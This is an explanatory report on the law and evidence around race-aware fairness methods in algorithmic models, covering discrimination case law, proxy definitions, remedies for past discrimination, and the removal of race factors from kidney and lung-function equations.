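In the credit data, fairness training lowered accuracy from 82 to 74 percent and slightly widened the gap. The researchers did not test race in any of the datasets, and they used a single training method whose software only approximates the ideal solution, but the proof covers any method of this kind. The proof is a problem for builders because the most accurate way to equalize selection rates is a separate cutoff for each group, which section 703(l) bans for employment tests.

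### Fair neural networks

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, looked for hidden group treatment inside neural networks. They used celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling," "young," "male" and "attractive." For 72 pairs of labels, they trained networks to predict one label, with a fairness penalty to equalize results across the other, the protected attribute. They repeated this at twelve penalty strengths and tested how accurately a simple classifier could identify the protected attribute from the network's last internal layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, accuracy tended to rise with the penalty. When the network predicted attractiveness and the penalty equalized results for men and women, the classifier could identify sex with 98 percent accuracy.

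To see whether sex affected the decisions, Lohaus and colleagues built a second network with two outputs, one for attractiveness and one for sex. A weighted sum of the two matched the fair network's decisions about as closely as a copy of the fair network retrained from a different random start. When they replaced each person's output for sex with a typical value for the other sex, up to 30 percent of decisions changed for the fairest networks, compared with about 7 percent when they only retrained the network. They conclude that the decisions of such networks are disparate treatment, because courts look at systematic behavior and the fair network behaves like one that sets cutoffs by inferred sex.

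This is good evidence that fairness training can produce hidden cutoffs, but a photograph shows a person's sex far more clearly than a loan file shows race. When the penalty narrowed the gap only from 15 to 10 points, few decisions changed, and Lohaus and colleagues could not tell whether disparate treatment had occurred. They also could not identify any individual who had lost out because of sex, since retraining changes some decisions anyway. They did not test methods that try to remove group information from the network's internal layers, and they do not expect the result to hold there.

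### When a proxy counts as race

In the Harvard admissions decision, the Supreme Court warned universities that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly." Applying that to a model requires a test for when another input amounts to race, and American law has never settled on one. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, distinguishes two ideas of a proxy that courts mix together. The first is a variable functionally equivalent to race, so that relying on it is disguised intentional discrimination. The second is a variable highly correlated with race, where the concern is its unequal effect. Courts have treated ancestry and geography as proxies but have declined to do so for pending criminal charges or certain hairstyles, which are also closely tied to race.

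Two other definitions come from outside those cases. Yang and Dobbie's formula measures how much of an input's weight stands in for race. The definition in Regulation B, as amended in 2026, depends on the lender's intention. The four definitions lead to different conclusions about years of experience in the trainee example, where the blind weight was 2.5.

| An input is a proxy if | Is experience a proxy for race? |
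|---|---|
| It is functionally equivalent to race | No, since it predicts performance within each group |
| It is correlated with race | Yes |
| Part of its weight stands in for race | One fifth of its weight is |
| Someone chose it to favor or disfavor a group | It depends on why the company included it |

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* doubts that the third definition can avoid the problem, because it assumes that race exists separately from its proxies. In 1920 a federal court decided whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was a "white person" who could become a citizen. On appeal, the judges framed the question for the Supreme Court in terms of his caste, blood and birthplace. If officials used such facts to assign race, a statistician cannot cleanly subtract race from them. The objection is persuasive about what race is, but it matters less for the calculation, which needs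 only a recorded category. Tests of a model's outputs have a different problem, since someone must still decide how large a racial difference is acceptable.

Intent is easiest to judge when the purpose is hostile. Kim observes that a builder who used race data to find close proxies for a disfavored group, and trained a model to exclude its members, would undoubtedly break the law even if the model never received race. Intent is harder to judge when the purpose is to help a group. Software that gives weight to hair length because long hair suggests an applicant is female uses a proxy because of its effect on a group, which is what the plaintiff in Feeney had to prove and could not. By 2026 some lawyers were arguing that a racial motive is enough to make a neutral rule unlawful.

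### Ricci v. DeStefano

The case that worries model builders most arose after New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a promotion test. In 2003 the city gave written and oral exams to 118 firefighters seeking to become lieutenants or captains. The company that designed the exams had interviewed extra minority firefighters to avoid bias, and every panel of oral examiners included minority members. But 58 percent of white candidates passed the lieutenant exam, compared with 32 percent of Black candidates. Under the city's rules, no Black candidate could have filled any of the 15 open positions.

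Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The civil service board split 2 to 2, so the results never took effect. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. One of them, Frank Ricci, has dyslexia and had paid someone to read the textbooks onto tape.

In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 for the firefighters. Justice Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the exam results because of the race of the successful candidates, which was disparate treatment however well intentioned. An employer may do that only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was large enough for a plaintiff to start a disparate-impact case, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally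 good alternative. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that nobody had a vested right to promotion, and that the city had good reason to doubt exams that gave the written part 60 percent of the weight.

A witness had suggested that counting the written part for 30 percent would have put Black candidates in contention. The Court's majority found no evidence that this formula was equally valid, and said that changing the weights could well have violated section 703(l), which bans altering test results by race. An employer does something close to this if it reweights a hiring model after scoring its current applicants because it dislikes the racial mix of the results.

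### Redesigning a test in advance

Ricci left employers free to think about race when they design a test. The Court said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to provide a fair opportunity for everyone, regardless of race. Kim reads the decision as protecting particular people who had prepared for an announced exam. Future applicants have no such claim to an employer's old criteria.

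An earlier decision, Hayden v. County of Nassau (1999), went further. Nassau County, New York, had agreed with the Justice Department to develop a police entrance exam with less adverse impact. In 1994 it gave applicants a 25-part test, analyzed the results, and decided to count only nine parts, a combination that still predicted performance but narrowed the racial gap. A federal appeals court rejected unsuccessful applicants' claim of discrimination. The county had wanted to reduce the gap, but it gave everyone the same exam and scored it the same way. The court did not treat the county's wish to reduce harm to Black applicants as an intent to harm others.

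Scoring only nine of the exam's 25 parts is much like choosing which inputs a model will use. But the county chose the parts after the exam, and a court today might find that too similar to Ricci. The applicants' best argument would be that they never knew which parts would count, and the county's would be that it had announced no results and taken nothing away. In Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department (2013), the same appeals court let the city replace an old promotion list with one from a new exam because the city had overhauled its testing in general.

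Employers may also widen the pool of applicants. In Duffy v. Wolle, another appeals court held that recruiting more women and minorities does not discriminate against white men, whose only harm is having to compete with a larger number of qualified applicants.

### Kim's argument that nobody is entitled to the unadjusted model

Kim builds on these cases to argue that many race-aware methods need no special justification because they are not discrimination. She claims that any problem has many equally good models, so a rejected applicant cannot point to one correct model that would have accepted them. She also claims that being aware of race differs from classifying people by race. Justice Kennedy drew a similar distinction in a 2007 school assignment case, writing that choosing sites for new schools with neighborhood demographics in mind would probably not trigger strict scrutiny.

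Suppose two models are equally accurate and each approves 600 of the bank's 1,000 test applicants.

| | White applicants (800) | Black applicants (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by model A | 520 | 80 |
| Approved by model B | 500 | 100 |
| Approved only by A | 70 | 10 |
| Approved only by B | 50 | 30 |

The bank picks B because its racial gap is smaller. Seventy white applicants lose a loan, but fifty others gain one, and ten Black applicants lose one. Kim argues that such mixed effects weaken the claim that the choice disadvantaged people because of their race. She also rejects using the Bostock test of changing one thing at a time on an entry inside the formula. She thinks the right question is whether the builder's decision to consider race caused the rejection, which is usually hard to answer without a fixed baseline.

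Her first claim is weaker when the bank has already built both models. If its records show that it would have used A but for the racial gap, the baseline is A, and the seventy can identify themselves. Discrimination law also does not usually require people to show that they were entitled to what they lost. An employer that chooses between two equally qualified candidates by race has broken the law, even though neither had a right to the job. Her second claim is stronger, because the bank applies B to everyone without asking anyone's race. It resembles the argument that won in Hayden, and it does not depend on how many other models exist.

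Kim sorts the techniques by how the builder uses race.

| Her assessment | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Lawful | Collecting more data on an underrepresented group, dropping inputs that reflect bias, and choosing a better target |
| Uncertain | Letting software remove inputs or adjust the model until the gap is small enough, or until accuracy is equal across groups |
| Probably unlawful | Choosing a fixed share of each group, or converting scores by race to make outcomes proportional |

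For example, if a builder finds that supervisors rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues, removing the ratings takes an unfair advantage away from white employees and gives nobody a preference. Predicting illness instead of medical costs is lawful for the same reason. In the uncertain cases, she thinks a model is legally safer when its builders can give a substantive reason for each choice, and more vulnerable the more it seems designed to produce racially proportional results. Pope and Sydnor's procedure should therefore be easier to defend than a penalty on the gap, because it has a stated purpose other than racial balance and doesn't try to close whatever gap remains.

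Kim, writing in 2022, relied partly on university admissions cases that the Harvard decision has since undermined. But at least one early case was consistent with her distinction between awareness and classification. In Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board (2023), a federal appeals court upheld race-neutral admissions rules that a Virginia school board had adopted partly to increase diversity at a selective high school. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two Justices dissenting.

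### Dropping one model and adopting another

In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), the law professor Thomas Nachbar treats correcting a model as two decisions, rejecting the old process and adopting a new one. The two decisions have to meet different legal requirements, so a firm has more room to act than if a court judged the whole correction at once.

The bank has two decisions to make: whether to stop using model A because it leads the bank to refuse too many Black applicants, and what to use instead. If the bank has not yet promised anyone a loan based on A's scores, dropping A disappoints no one who relied on them, and Ricci should not prevent it. The bank is then in a stronger position if it builds a new model for accuracy and checks the racial gap afterward than if it searches for whichever model produces the racial mix it wants.

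Rejecting one model is hard to separate from adopting another when the bank has only two candidates, because dropping A means adopting B. It is even harder when software ranks thousands of models by both accuracy and racial gap, since it rejects and adopts in a single step. To rely on Nachbar's distinction, a bank would have to keep the steps separate and record its reasons for each. Even then, a court could decide that choosing a formula this way counts as considering race, which Regulation B forbids.

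## Justifying a racial classification as a remedy

If a court finds that a model classifies people by race, its owner can still argue that the classification is a lawful remedy for discrimination. A private employer can point to an imbalance in its workforce without admitting that it caused the imbalance. A government body must also satisfy the Constitution, which in practice means showing that it discriminated in the past. The bank has neither defense for its credit scores, because Regulation B prohibits using race in them for any reason. It could use the private employer's defense for a model it uses to hire staff.

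### The employer's defense: Weber and Johnson

In 1974 Black people made up about 39 percent of the labor force around Kaiser Aluminum's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, but held only 5 of its 273 skilled craft jobs. Kaiser and the steelworkers' union agreed to train production workers for those jobs and to reserve half the training places for Black workers until the Black share of craft jobs approached the Black share of the local labor force. The first class had seven Black and six white trainees. Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than any of the Black trainees, sued after Kaiser turned him down.

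Weber lost his Title VII challenge in Steelworkers v. Weber (1979). Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, conceded that Weber's literal reading of the statute had some force, but relied on its purpose, which was to open jobs long closed to Black workers. Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987) extended the holding to public employers and to preferences based on sex. A county agency in California, where women held none of the 238 skilled craft jobs, promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75 to her 73 in an interview. The agency's short-term goal was to place 3 women in 55 expected openings.

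Under these cases a plan is valid if it meets three conditions:

1. It responds to a "manifest imbalance" in job categories that were traditionally segregated.
2. It does not "unnecessarily trammel" the interests of other employees or bar them from advancement.
3. It is temporary, if it sets aside a specific number of positions.

The employer only has to cite the plan as its reason for the decision. The plaintiff must then prove the plan is invalid.

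### Bent's argument that a fairness constraint could qualify

A fairness constraint limits the racial gap in a model's results while software fits the model. For example, a bank might require its hiring model to select each racial group at a rate at least four fifths that of the group with the highest rate. Bent accepts that a rejected applicant could easily show that such a constraint took race into account, so the employer would need a defense.

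He first has to show that Ricci, the case about the discarded firefighter exam, does not apply. In 2011, a federal appeals court distinguished Ricci from Weber and Johnson. Under that distinction, an employer that sets up a procedure in advance to open opportunities to a whole group has an affirmative action plan, while one that throws out results because of their racial makeup falls under Ricci. An employer that adds a constraint while designing its model falls under Weber.

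Bent thinks the imbalance condition is the hardest of the three to meet. A technology company could meet it for a constraint that helps women, because men have historically dominated technical jobs. He sees little difficulty with the second condition, since the constraint is only one part of the model and white applicants can still win jobs. He would not, however, use a strict racial target to choose whom to fire. The third condition would probably apply only to a constraint that requires equal selection rates, but he advises every employer to keep checking whether it still needs its constraint.

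That advice matters more than he suggests. Kaiser's quota had a built-in end point, which the company could identify by counting its craft workers. A constraint on a model instead adjusts for a gap in predictions, which may persist long after the workforce is balanced. An employer that does not tie the constraint to its workforce figures will be using race to maintain a balance, which Johnson does not allow.

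Bent proposes a second trigger for employers with no imbalance. They could add a constraint if the unconstrained model would probably produce a gap large enough to start a disparate-impact case, without first asking whether they could defend the gap. The hiring model from the background section, which advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, would qualify under the 80 percent rule. It barely qualifies under the other common test, a gap of more than two or three standard deviations, because its gap is about 2.15.

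This second trigger has lost much of its support. Bent relied on guidelines that let employers act on a *potential* adverse impact, and DirectEmployers (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to rescind them in June 2026. That same month, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which also leaves employers with less liability to avoid.

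### What Croson requires of government

Richmond, Virginia, required its main construction contractors to subcontract at least 30 percent of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. The city's population was half Black, but minority-owned firms had received 0.67 percent of its main construction contracts over five years. In Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co. (1989), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down the requirement.

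The Court thought the city should have compared the share of work that minority firms received with the number of minority firms qualified to do it, rather than with the minority share of the population, since most residents are not contractors. The city also had no evidence of discrimination by anyone in its construction industry and had not tied the 30 percent figure to any injury. Its plan covered groups, such as Aleuts, that it had no reason to think Richmond had ever excluded.

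City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co. still allowed governments to use racial classifications as a remedy in some circumstances. A large gap between the number of qualified minority firms and the number hired could support an inference of discrimination. A city could also act if it had been a "passive participant" in discrimination, for example by paying contractors who shut out minority subcontractors. The city needed a "strong basis in evidence" for its remedy, a phrase the Court later used in Ricci.

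A public employer must satisfy both Croson and Title VII. The county agency in Johnson won without a finding that it had discriminated, but the Court decided that case only under Title VII. Bent suggests that a government might have a compelling interest in stopping its own model from reproducing past discrimination, but admits that the point is unsettled.

### Ho and Xiang's argument for the contracting cases

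The university-admissions cases relied on a different interest, diversity. In Regents of the University of California v. Bakke (1978), the medical school at Davis was too new to have a record of discrimination to remedy, and Justice Powell thought discrimination by society at large was too vague a basis for a racial preference. He accepted diversity as a justification, provided that the school considered each applicant as an individual. The Court later applied that condition to strike down the University of Michigan's fixed 20 points for minority applicants and to uphold its law school's preference, which gave race no fixed weight.

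Ho and Xiang argue that no fairness technique can meet the condition, because any preference in a model is a number. They consider separate loan cutoffs by race functionally the same as Michigan's points. Taken to its limit, the condition would give everyone a right to a human decision. Putting a person in charge of the model would help only if that person rebalanced the scores in their head, where nobody could measure the preference. They also find the condition incoherent, because a university must use race no more than necessary but cannot know how much it is using race without putting a number on it.

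They consider three ways for a builder to escape the admissions cases:

- **Race is only one input among many.** This was also true at Michigan, which counted grades, test scores, essays and residency. The number of inputs reveals nothing about how much race matters.
- **The builder uses race in training and withholds it afterward.** Suppose minority students avoid elective computing courses because they feel unwelcome there. The number of electives then predicts job performance well for the majority and hardly at all for the minority. A model that has to treat the electives alike for everyone will be both less accurate and less fair, which makes it hard to defend as narrowly tailored.
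- **The builder uses proxies such as names.** This is less risky, but a court that sees a racial motive may still treat the method as affirmative action.

The contracting cases, by contrast, depend on statistics. Governments justify their programs with disparity studies, which compare minority firms' share of the qualified market with their share of contracts. Some programs then adjust bids by a fixed percentage. If an agency adds 10 percent to other firms' prices when it compares bids, a minority-owned firm bidding $1.08 million beats another firm bidding $1 million. In 2008, a federal appeals court struck down a Defense Department program of this kind, faulting the studies but not forbidding the adjustment itself.

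Ho and Xiang see two practical advantages for model builders in basing a correction on evidence of bias. First, the evidence determines the size of the correction, which builders now set with wide discretion and little guidance. If Michigan had shown that its preference for alumni's children put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, the 20-point bonus would have matched the measured disadvantage. Second, knowing the source of the bias helps builders choose the right technique. An employer that knows why electives are misleading can change the weight on them, which is more precise than lowering the cutoff for every minority applicant.

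Their approach can also count against using a protected attribute. If courts convicted women less often than men for the same conduct, a risk tool with separate models for each sex, such as the one in the Loomis case, would preserve that leniency.

They concede that the approach protects minorities less than many people would like. An agency that trains a hiring model on a technology company's data might inherit the company's bias but struggle to show that it was responsible for that bias. An agency with no history of discrimination might be unable to act even when tests show that its new model will be biased.

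### Measuring an agency's own past discrimination

Suppose a state housing agency made home loans for ten years and now wants to predict which applicants will default. A quarter of its borrowers were Black. The agency suspects that its loan officers overcharged these borrowers and that some defaulted as a result. To decide how large a remedy should be, it would need to make four estimates.

The agency first needs proof of the discrimination it wants to remedy. It compares the interest rates of Black and white borrowers with the same income, debts, credit history and loan size, and finds that Black borrowers paid rates 1 percentage point higher. It also looks for individual cases, such as complaints or instructions to loan officers, because the gap might reflect something the files omit.

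The agency then estimates how much damage the overcharge did by comparing otherwise similar loans made before and after a general rise in its interest rates. It does not compare Black borrowers with white borrowers, because the two groups may differ in ways other than the overcharge. It finds that each extra percentage point of interest led to 2 more defaults per 100 loans.

Next, the agency estimates how much this damage affects the scores. It fits its race-blind model to the existing records, then to the same records with the estimated extra defaults removed.

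| Average predicted risk of default | Black applicants | White applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to the original records | 12.0% | 8.0% | 4.0 points |
| Model fitted to the corrected records | 10.6% | 7.8% | 2.8 points |

White applicants' scores fall slightly because the race-blind model had spread part of the error to people who resembled the overcharged borrowers. Only 1.2 points of the 4-point gap trace to the agency. The other 2.8 may reflect discrimination by employers or other lenders, but under *Croson* the agency may not use race to remedy societal discrimination. A remedy that closed the whole gap would therefore be more than three times too large.

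Finally, the agency must give a range for its estimate and decide when the remedy ends. If the data are consistent with anything from 0.3 to 2.1 points, a court may ask why the agency chose the middle. The remedy also loses its justification as untainted loans replace the old ones in the records.

After doing all this, the agency could raise the cutoff for Black applicants by 1.2 points relative to the cutoff for white applicants. It would probably lose in court, because strict scrutiny requires the government to consider race-neutral alternatives, and the model fitted to the corrected records removes the same error without using anyone's race. The more precisely an agency can trace its discrimination, the less it needs a racial cutoff. The case for a racial cutoff is stronger where the agency turned Black applicants away and so has no records to correct.

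Overcharged borrowers could also use the study as evidence to sue the agency. If the agency put the 1.2 points into a credit score as a racial cutoff, it would still violate Regulation B, so the constitutional defense is more useful for grants or contracts.

### The government defense since 2023

The Harvard decision ended the diversity interest, leaving the interest in remedying past discrimination. Whether Ho and Xiang's version of that interest survives depends on how specific the evidence of past discrimination must be. In *Landscape Consultants of Texas, Inc. v. City of Houston* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled against the city and a local management district on that question.

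The district had given minority-owned firms up to 10 points out of 100 when it scored bids. In 2022, a landscaping company lost a $350,000 contract because it was white-owned, although it beat the winner in every other category. About 95 percent of the workers at the company and its sister company belonged to racial minorities. Houston set subcontracting goals and raised the goal for this kind of work from 11 to 19 percent.

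Houston had the kind of evidence that earlier contracting cases had invited, a 2024 disparity study finding that the city underused minority-owned firms. The city's expert concluded that Houston was a passive participant in discrimination but conceded that the study identified no specific discriminatory act. The court held that Harvard governs contracting too, found the study inadequate, and barred the racial parts of both programs. It relied on Louisiana v. Callais (April 2026), a voting-rights case in which the Supreme Court said that a government must identify the particular discrimination it means to remedy.

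Ho and Xiang had warned that the doctrine was unstable. The trial court in the Houston case rejected their distinction between contracting and admissions, and it found a general disparity study insufficient. Its ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and Bradley (2026) reports that both public bodies were considering an appeal. The court also noted that the study did not look for specific violations, so an agency that identified them would have a better case. Coleman (2026), in *Court Declares USDA's 'Socially Disadvantaged' Farmer Preferences Unconstitutional*, reports that a court also ruled against racial preferences in federal farm programs in November.

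### The employer defense since 2023

Weber and Johnson remain binding, and the Supreme Court has not extended Harvard to Title VII, as the law firm Venable (2026) noted in January. Congress also provided in the 1991 Civil Rights Act that its amendments did not affect affirmative action "in accordance with the law." Some scholars read that phrase as approval of the two cases, but it could equally leave the courts to decide what the law is.

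Weber's reasoning is more vulnerable than its result because it put the purpose of Title VII ahead of the statute's words, while Bostock and Ames both turned on those words. The Justice Department makes this argument in *United States v. State of Minnesota*, which it filed in January 2026. According to Martire and Hefter (2026), the state requires its agencies to consider affirmative action goals in staffing decisions. The government has since narrowed the case to a challenge to the policy itself, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ retreats by walking back affirmative action hiring lawsuit* (2026).

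A three-judge court will hear Minnesota's motion to dismiss on March 16, 2027. The court must follow Weber and Johnson, but its decision can be appealed directly to the Supreme Court, which could overrule them. In August 2026, one of its judges, Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz, dismissed a separate federal suit over a Minneapolis policy protecting some teachers from layoffs. According to The New York Sun's *Federal Judge Dismisses Case Against Minneapolis Public Schools*, he nonetheless expressed "grave doubts" about the policy's legality.

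### Kim's objection to the starting point

Kim thinks many race-aware techniques are not discrimination, so she objects to defending them as affirmative action, because that defense concedes that the builder needs a justification. Bent accepts that, under Title VII, a race-aware fairness constraint would probably give rejected applicants an initial case of discrimination. That concession mattered less in 2020, before Harvard and the attack on Weber, than it does now. On the constitutional question he is closer to Kim, suggesting that some constraints may be race-neutral and that a model could narrow racial gaps without receiving anyone's race.

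Her objection does little to defend a separate cutoff or a race column, because both treat applicants differently by race. It helps the housing agency much more, because the agency could defend the model fitted to corrected records as more accurate. The evidence of overcharging would explain why the old records were wrong, and the agency would not have to ask a court to approve a racial preference.

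## Models in use that took race as an input: medicine and schools

Hospitals have already faced a problem like the housing agency's. From 1999, American laboratories used formulas that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function, and the national transplant network later had to work out how much waiting time each patient had lost as a result. Doctors also used race to interpret lung tests and to decide whether retired football players had dementia, and schools used it to predict which students would drop out.

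### The race factor in kidney estimates

Kidneys filter a waste product called creatinine out of the blood. Measuring the filtering rate directly is slow, so laboratories usually estimate it from the patient's blood creatinine level, age and sex. Healthy young adults score around 100. In the United States, a patient who has not started dialysis builds up waiting time for a transplant only once their score is 20 or below.

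The 2009 version of the formula, known as CKD-EPI, multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159. An estimate of 18 became 20.9, which was too high for the patient to begin accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant. A 1999 formula used a factor of 1.21.

The formula included the factor because earlier studies had found more creatinine, on average, in the blood of Black participants than in that of other people with the same measured kidney function, as *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* explains. A formula without race made Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were. Researchers attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, since muscle produces creatinine, but that explanation has since lost credibility. The difference in the data remained, and anyone revising the formula had to deal with it.

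In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which worked for ten months and recommended that every American laboratory switch to a new equation without race. The new equation isn't the old one with the factor deleted, because its makers refitted all the other numbers. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the two equations are:

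2009: 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, then × 1.159 if he is Black

2021: 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

| 55-year-old man with creatinine of 3.6 | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| Not Black | 17.9 | 19.1 |

The 2021 result falls between the two old ones, as a race-blind prediction should. It puts the Black man below the limit of 20 and slightly raises the other man's estimated kidney function.

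The task force relied mainly on a study led by Inker, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. Inker and colleagues compared each equation with directly measured kidney function in 4,050 people, about one in seven of them Black. The table gives the median error in points.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
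| 2009, with the factor simply deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old factor overcorrected, so it was a poor estimate even of the difference it was meant to capture. The new equation's error for Black patients is about as large as the old one's but in the opposite direction, and its error for everyone else is clearly larger. All three equations give estimates within 30 percent of the measured value for at least 85 percent of patients in both groups. The errors are medians over every level of kidney function, so they don't show how large the error is near 20, where it matters most for transplants.

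The revision also changed who is classified as having chronic kidney disease. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* reports that the 2021 equation lowers the estimated number of American adults with the disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million, though the number rises among Black adults. A lower score helps a patient who needs a specialist or a transplant, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug that the kidneys clear.

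A blood test for another substance, cystatin C, would avoid much of this trade-off because estimates based on it do not depend on race. Inker and colleagues found that an equation using both substances, but not race, was more accurate and produced smaller racial differences. But the test is relatively expensive, and not every laboratory offers it.

### Giving back the waiting time

In mid-2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, stopped hospitals from submitting race-adjusted scores. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the change did not apply to Black patients already on the list. In January 2023 the network therefore gave hospitals a year to search their records. If a Black candidate had once scored above 20 with the factor and would have scored 20 or less without it, the hospital had to request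 that the candidate's waiting time start from that earlier date.

According to the opinion in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* on FindLaw, a blood test on September 11, 2011 gave Dexter Welch a score of 23 with the factor and 19 without it. Waiting time also starts when a patient begins dialysis, so his had started on April 24, 2018. After the hospital's search, the start moved back to 2011, and the credit gave him 2,417 more days. Each day is worth 1/365 of a point in the kidney ranking, so he gained 6.62 points. But Welch had become too ill for a transplant, and the hospital had made him inactive on the list in October 2022, more than a year before he learned of the credit.

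epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 candidates received credit for extra waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The figures come from a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that followed more than 181,000 adults and linked the race-neutral policy to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The researchers found no loss of access for other groups, according to Hooper Lundy's *Corrections to Race-Based Kidney Function Estimates* (2026). Because donated kidneys are scarce, some candidates presumably waited longer, but the delay was spread over too many people to show up in the results.

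Patients needed old laboratory records to receive the waiting-time credit. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant center, of whom only 109 received the credit. Another 104 lacked the records, and nine had died.

The credit is race-conscious, but it was limited to Black candidates because hospitals had applied the factor only to them. A rule covering anyone whose score a hospital had multiplied by the factor would reach the same people without naming a race. The network could also identify a specific practice, the people it had affected and the number of days each had lost, whereas Houston's disparity study identified no specific discriminatory act. If any racial remedy can satisfy the test in Croson, this one has a good chance.

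### The kidney lawsuits

By October 2024, patients had filed at least ten lawsuits against the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that managed the transplant waiting list under a federal contract, according to a Reuters count cited in *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility* (Robinson, 2024). Their main federal claim is under Title VI, so they must prove intentional discrimination.

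The formula explicitly included race as a multiplier, but the defendants in Welch's case, UNOS and Vanderbilt University Medical Center, argued under the test from Feeney, the veterans' preference case, that nobody had adopted the factor because of its harm to Black patients. Vanderbilt added that it had applied an accepted medical standard in good faith.

The Tennessee court refused to dismiss the claim in February 2025. It applied the Feeney test rather than Johnson Controls, under which a rule that names a protected attribute needs no further proof of purpose. The court held that Welch had adequately alleged that the defendants were at least deliberately indifferent to known discrimination. He alleged that UNOS's policy allowed the factor, that Vanderbilt applied it to him, and that both kept using it after critics had questioned the science.

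Midpage (2025) reports that the court found a genuine factual dispute about Vanderbilt's intent and left it for trial. The hospital could still defend itself by arguing that it acted in good faith, whereas under Johnson Controls it might simply have lost. The court also had to consider whether race had made the difference, since many factors affect who is offered a kidney.

The Title VI claim against UNOS failed for an unrelated reason. The statute applies only to recipients of federal financial assistance, and the court concluded that the government was instead paying UNOS for a service. A claim under Tennessee's civil rights law survived. In Georgia, a judge let a Black veteran's Title VI suit against UNOS go ahead in February 2026, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*. That month, a judge in Los Angeles was deciding whether a suit against UNOS and the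 hospital Cedars-Sinai could proceed as a class action, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

In another proposed class action, UNOS has argued that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. The hospitals say that they followed the network's policy and the profession's standard. UNOS and the hospitals each rely on someone else's choice. A similar defense failed when Arizona blamed the insurers for its annuities, but Arizona was an employer under Title VII and had chosen the insurers itself.

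### Lung function and the definition of normal

In kidney testing, race helped estimate a quantity that the laboratory had not measured. In a lung test, a spirometer measures the patient's breath directly, and race affects only the reading the doctor expects. Until recently, the standard tables set a lower expected value for Black patients than for white patients of the same age, sex and height.

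Suppose the expected breath is 4.0 liters for a white man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height, and that a doctor considers any result under 80 percent of the expected value impaired. A table without race gives an expected value of 3.7 liters for both.

| Measured breath | White man, old table | Black man, old table | Either man, table without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 liters | 73%, impaired | 85%, normal | 78%, impaired |
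| 3.1 liters | 78%, impaired | 91%, normal | 84%, normal |

When race is dropped, the Black man's 2.9 liters counts as a sign of disease and the white man's 3.1 as normal. The American Thoracic Society recommended this change in April 2023. The main reason, according to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, is that low lung function is associated with a similar increase in the risk of death in every racial group, and adjusting for race does not improve predictions of illness. If a reading of 2.9 liters is equally dangerous for both men, calling it normal for one of them is a mistake.

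Diao and colleagues estimated the effects of the new equations in a 2024 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used data on 369,077 people from the UK Biobank, the transplant registry and two American health studies, and projected the results onto the 249 million Americans able to take the test. The new equations might change the diagnosis of lung impairment for 12.5 million people. One category of impairment would become 141 percent more common among Black people and 69 percent less common among white people. The old and new equations were about equally good at predicting symptoms, new disease and death.

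Studies of patients have had similar results. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that race-neutral values put 22.8 percent of Black patients in a more severe category and 19.3 percent of white patients in a less severe one. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that equations with race did not explain breathlessness or damage visible on chest scans better than equations without it.

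*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* reached a less favorable result. Leaving race out changed whether 137 of 367 Black participants showed a restrictive pattern, meaning lungs that hold too little air. The researchers counted most of the new abnormal readings as false alarms, but they treated the equation with race as correct, so the count shows how much the two equations disagree and can't show which is right.

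Whether the change helps Black patients depends on how the result is used. A diagnosis can lead to earlier treatment, but it can also make a surgeon less willing to operate or disqualify someone from a job that requires healthy lungs. Diao and colleagues estimated that 2.28 million people's eligibility for such jobs might change. They also projected that annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans.

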